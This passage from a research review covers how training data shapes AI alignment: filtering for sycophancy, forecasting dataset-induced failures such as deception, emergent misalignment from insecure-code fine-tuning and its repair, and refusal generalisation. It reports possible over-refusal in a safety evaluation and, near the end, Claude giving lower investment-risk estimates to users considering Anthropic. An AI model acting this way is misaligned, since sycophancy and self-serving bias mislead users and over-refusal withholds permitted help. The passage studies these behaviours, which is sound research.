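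Blank and colleagues also tried a method that compares activations for each pair with the overall change in the model. The method's developers had used it to eliminate 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by removing 30,000 pairs, but removing 60,000 pairs here did not reduce sycophancy. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a team could discard 70% of the dataset at random without reducing sycophancy. Blank and colleagues recommend drawing both answers in each pair from models with similar levels of sycophancy, which a team can do before it has any data to filter.

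### Predicting the effect before training

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to judge datasets as a whole, using more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would increase a specific failure, such as deception. On a balanced test where guessing gives 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, so even strong models could not predict the effect of training by reading a sample of the data.

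A more structured method reached 69.7%. A language model searched the dataset and rated how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combined these ratings with how often each failure had occurred in earlier training runs and how prone the model already was to it. Unlike the gradient test on insecure code, this method doesn't need a misaligned version of the model, but it needs results from other models, and the team must list the possible failures. When Chen and colleagues used its signals to filter real data, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests but showed no clear benefit in open conversation.

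Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

### Safety training that reaches beyond its examples

If a few thousand bad examples on one subject can make a model misbehave on all subjects, good examples might generalise just as widely. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with Evans, calls this possibility "emergent alignment". Gaps in safety data would then be much less serious, because a model could behave well in situations that no example covers.

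Wang and colleagues found strong evidence that developers can repair a misaligned model without supplying an example of each kind of misbehaviour. Training on insecure code had misaligned GPT-4o, but it no longer showed the misalignment after further training on 200 harmless examples. Harmless data worked even when it had nothing to do with alignment. However, GPT-4o had behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, and restoring good behaviour may be far easier than teaching a model to handle a harm it has never handled properly.

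DataShield produced a similar result with models that were not misaligned. Training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the lowest compliance scores made all three models safer than the originals. Harmful answers to DirectHarm4 fell from 11.0% to 0.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 9.5% to zero for Qwen2.5. Alpaca's everyday instructions presumably did not cover most of the tested harms. However, the score would favour any refusals in Alpaca, whereas He and colleagues had filtered refusals out of their own data. The test also included no harmless requests, so some of the gain may be over-refusal.

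Brito and colleagues tested this more directly. Refusals carried over well to a minority group omitted from training, and less well to an omitted jailbreak method. This also suggests that refusal may be a general tendency that training can raise or lower across subjects.

It is less clear how long such gains last. Anthropic has used AI systems to develop training against alignment failures, but did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

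Models can also fail on requests they have no reason to refuse. Qureshi describes research by Evans in which Claude estimated the probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. It gave lower estimates to users who said they might invest in Anthropic, its developer, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI. Claude's safety training had not prevented this, and no single answer would look wrong to an annotator. The bias appears only when someone asks the same question several times with different company names.
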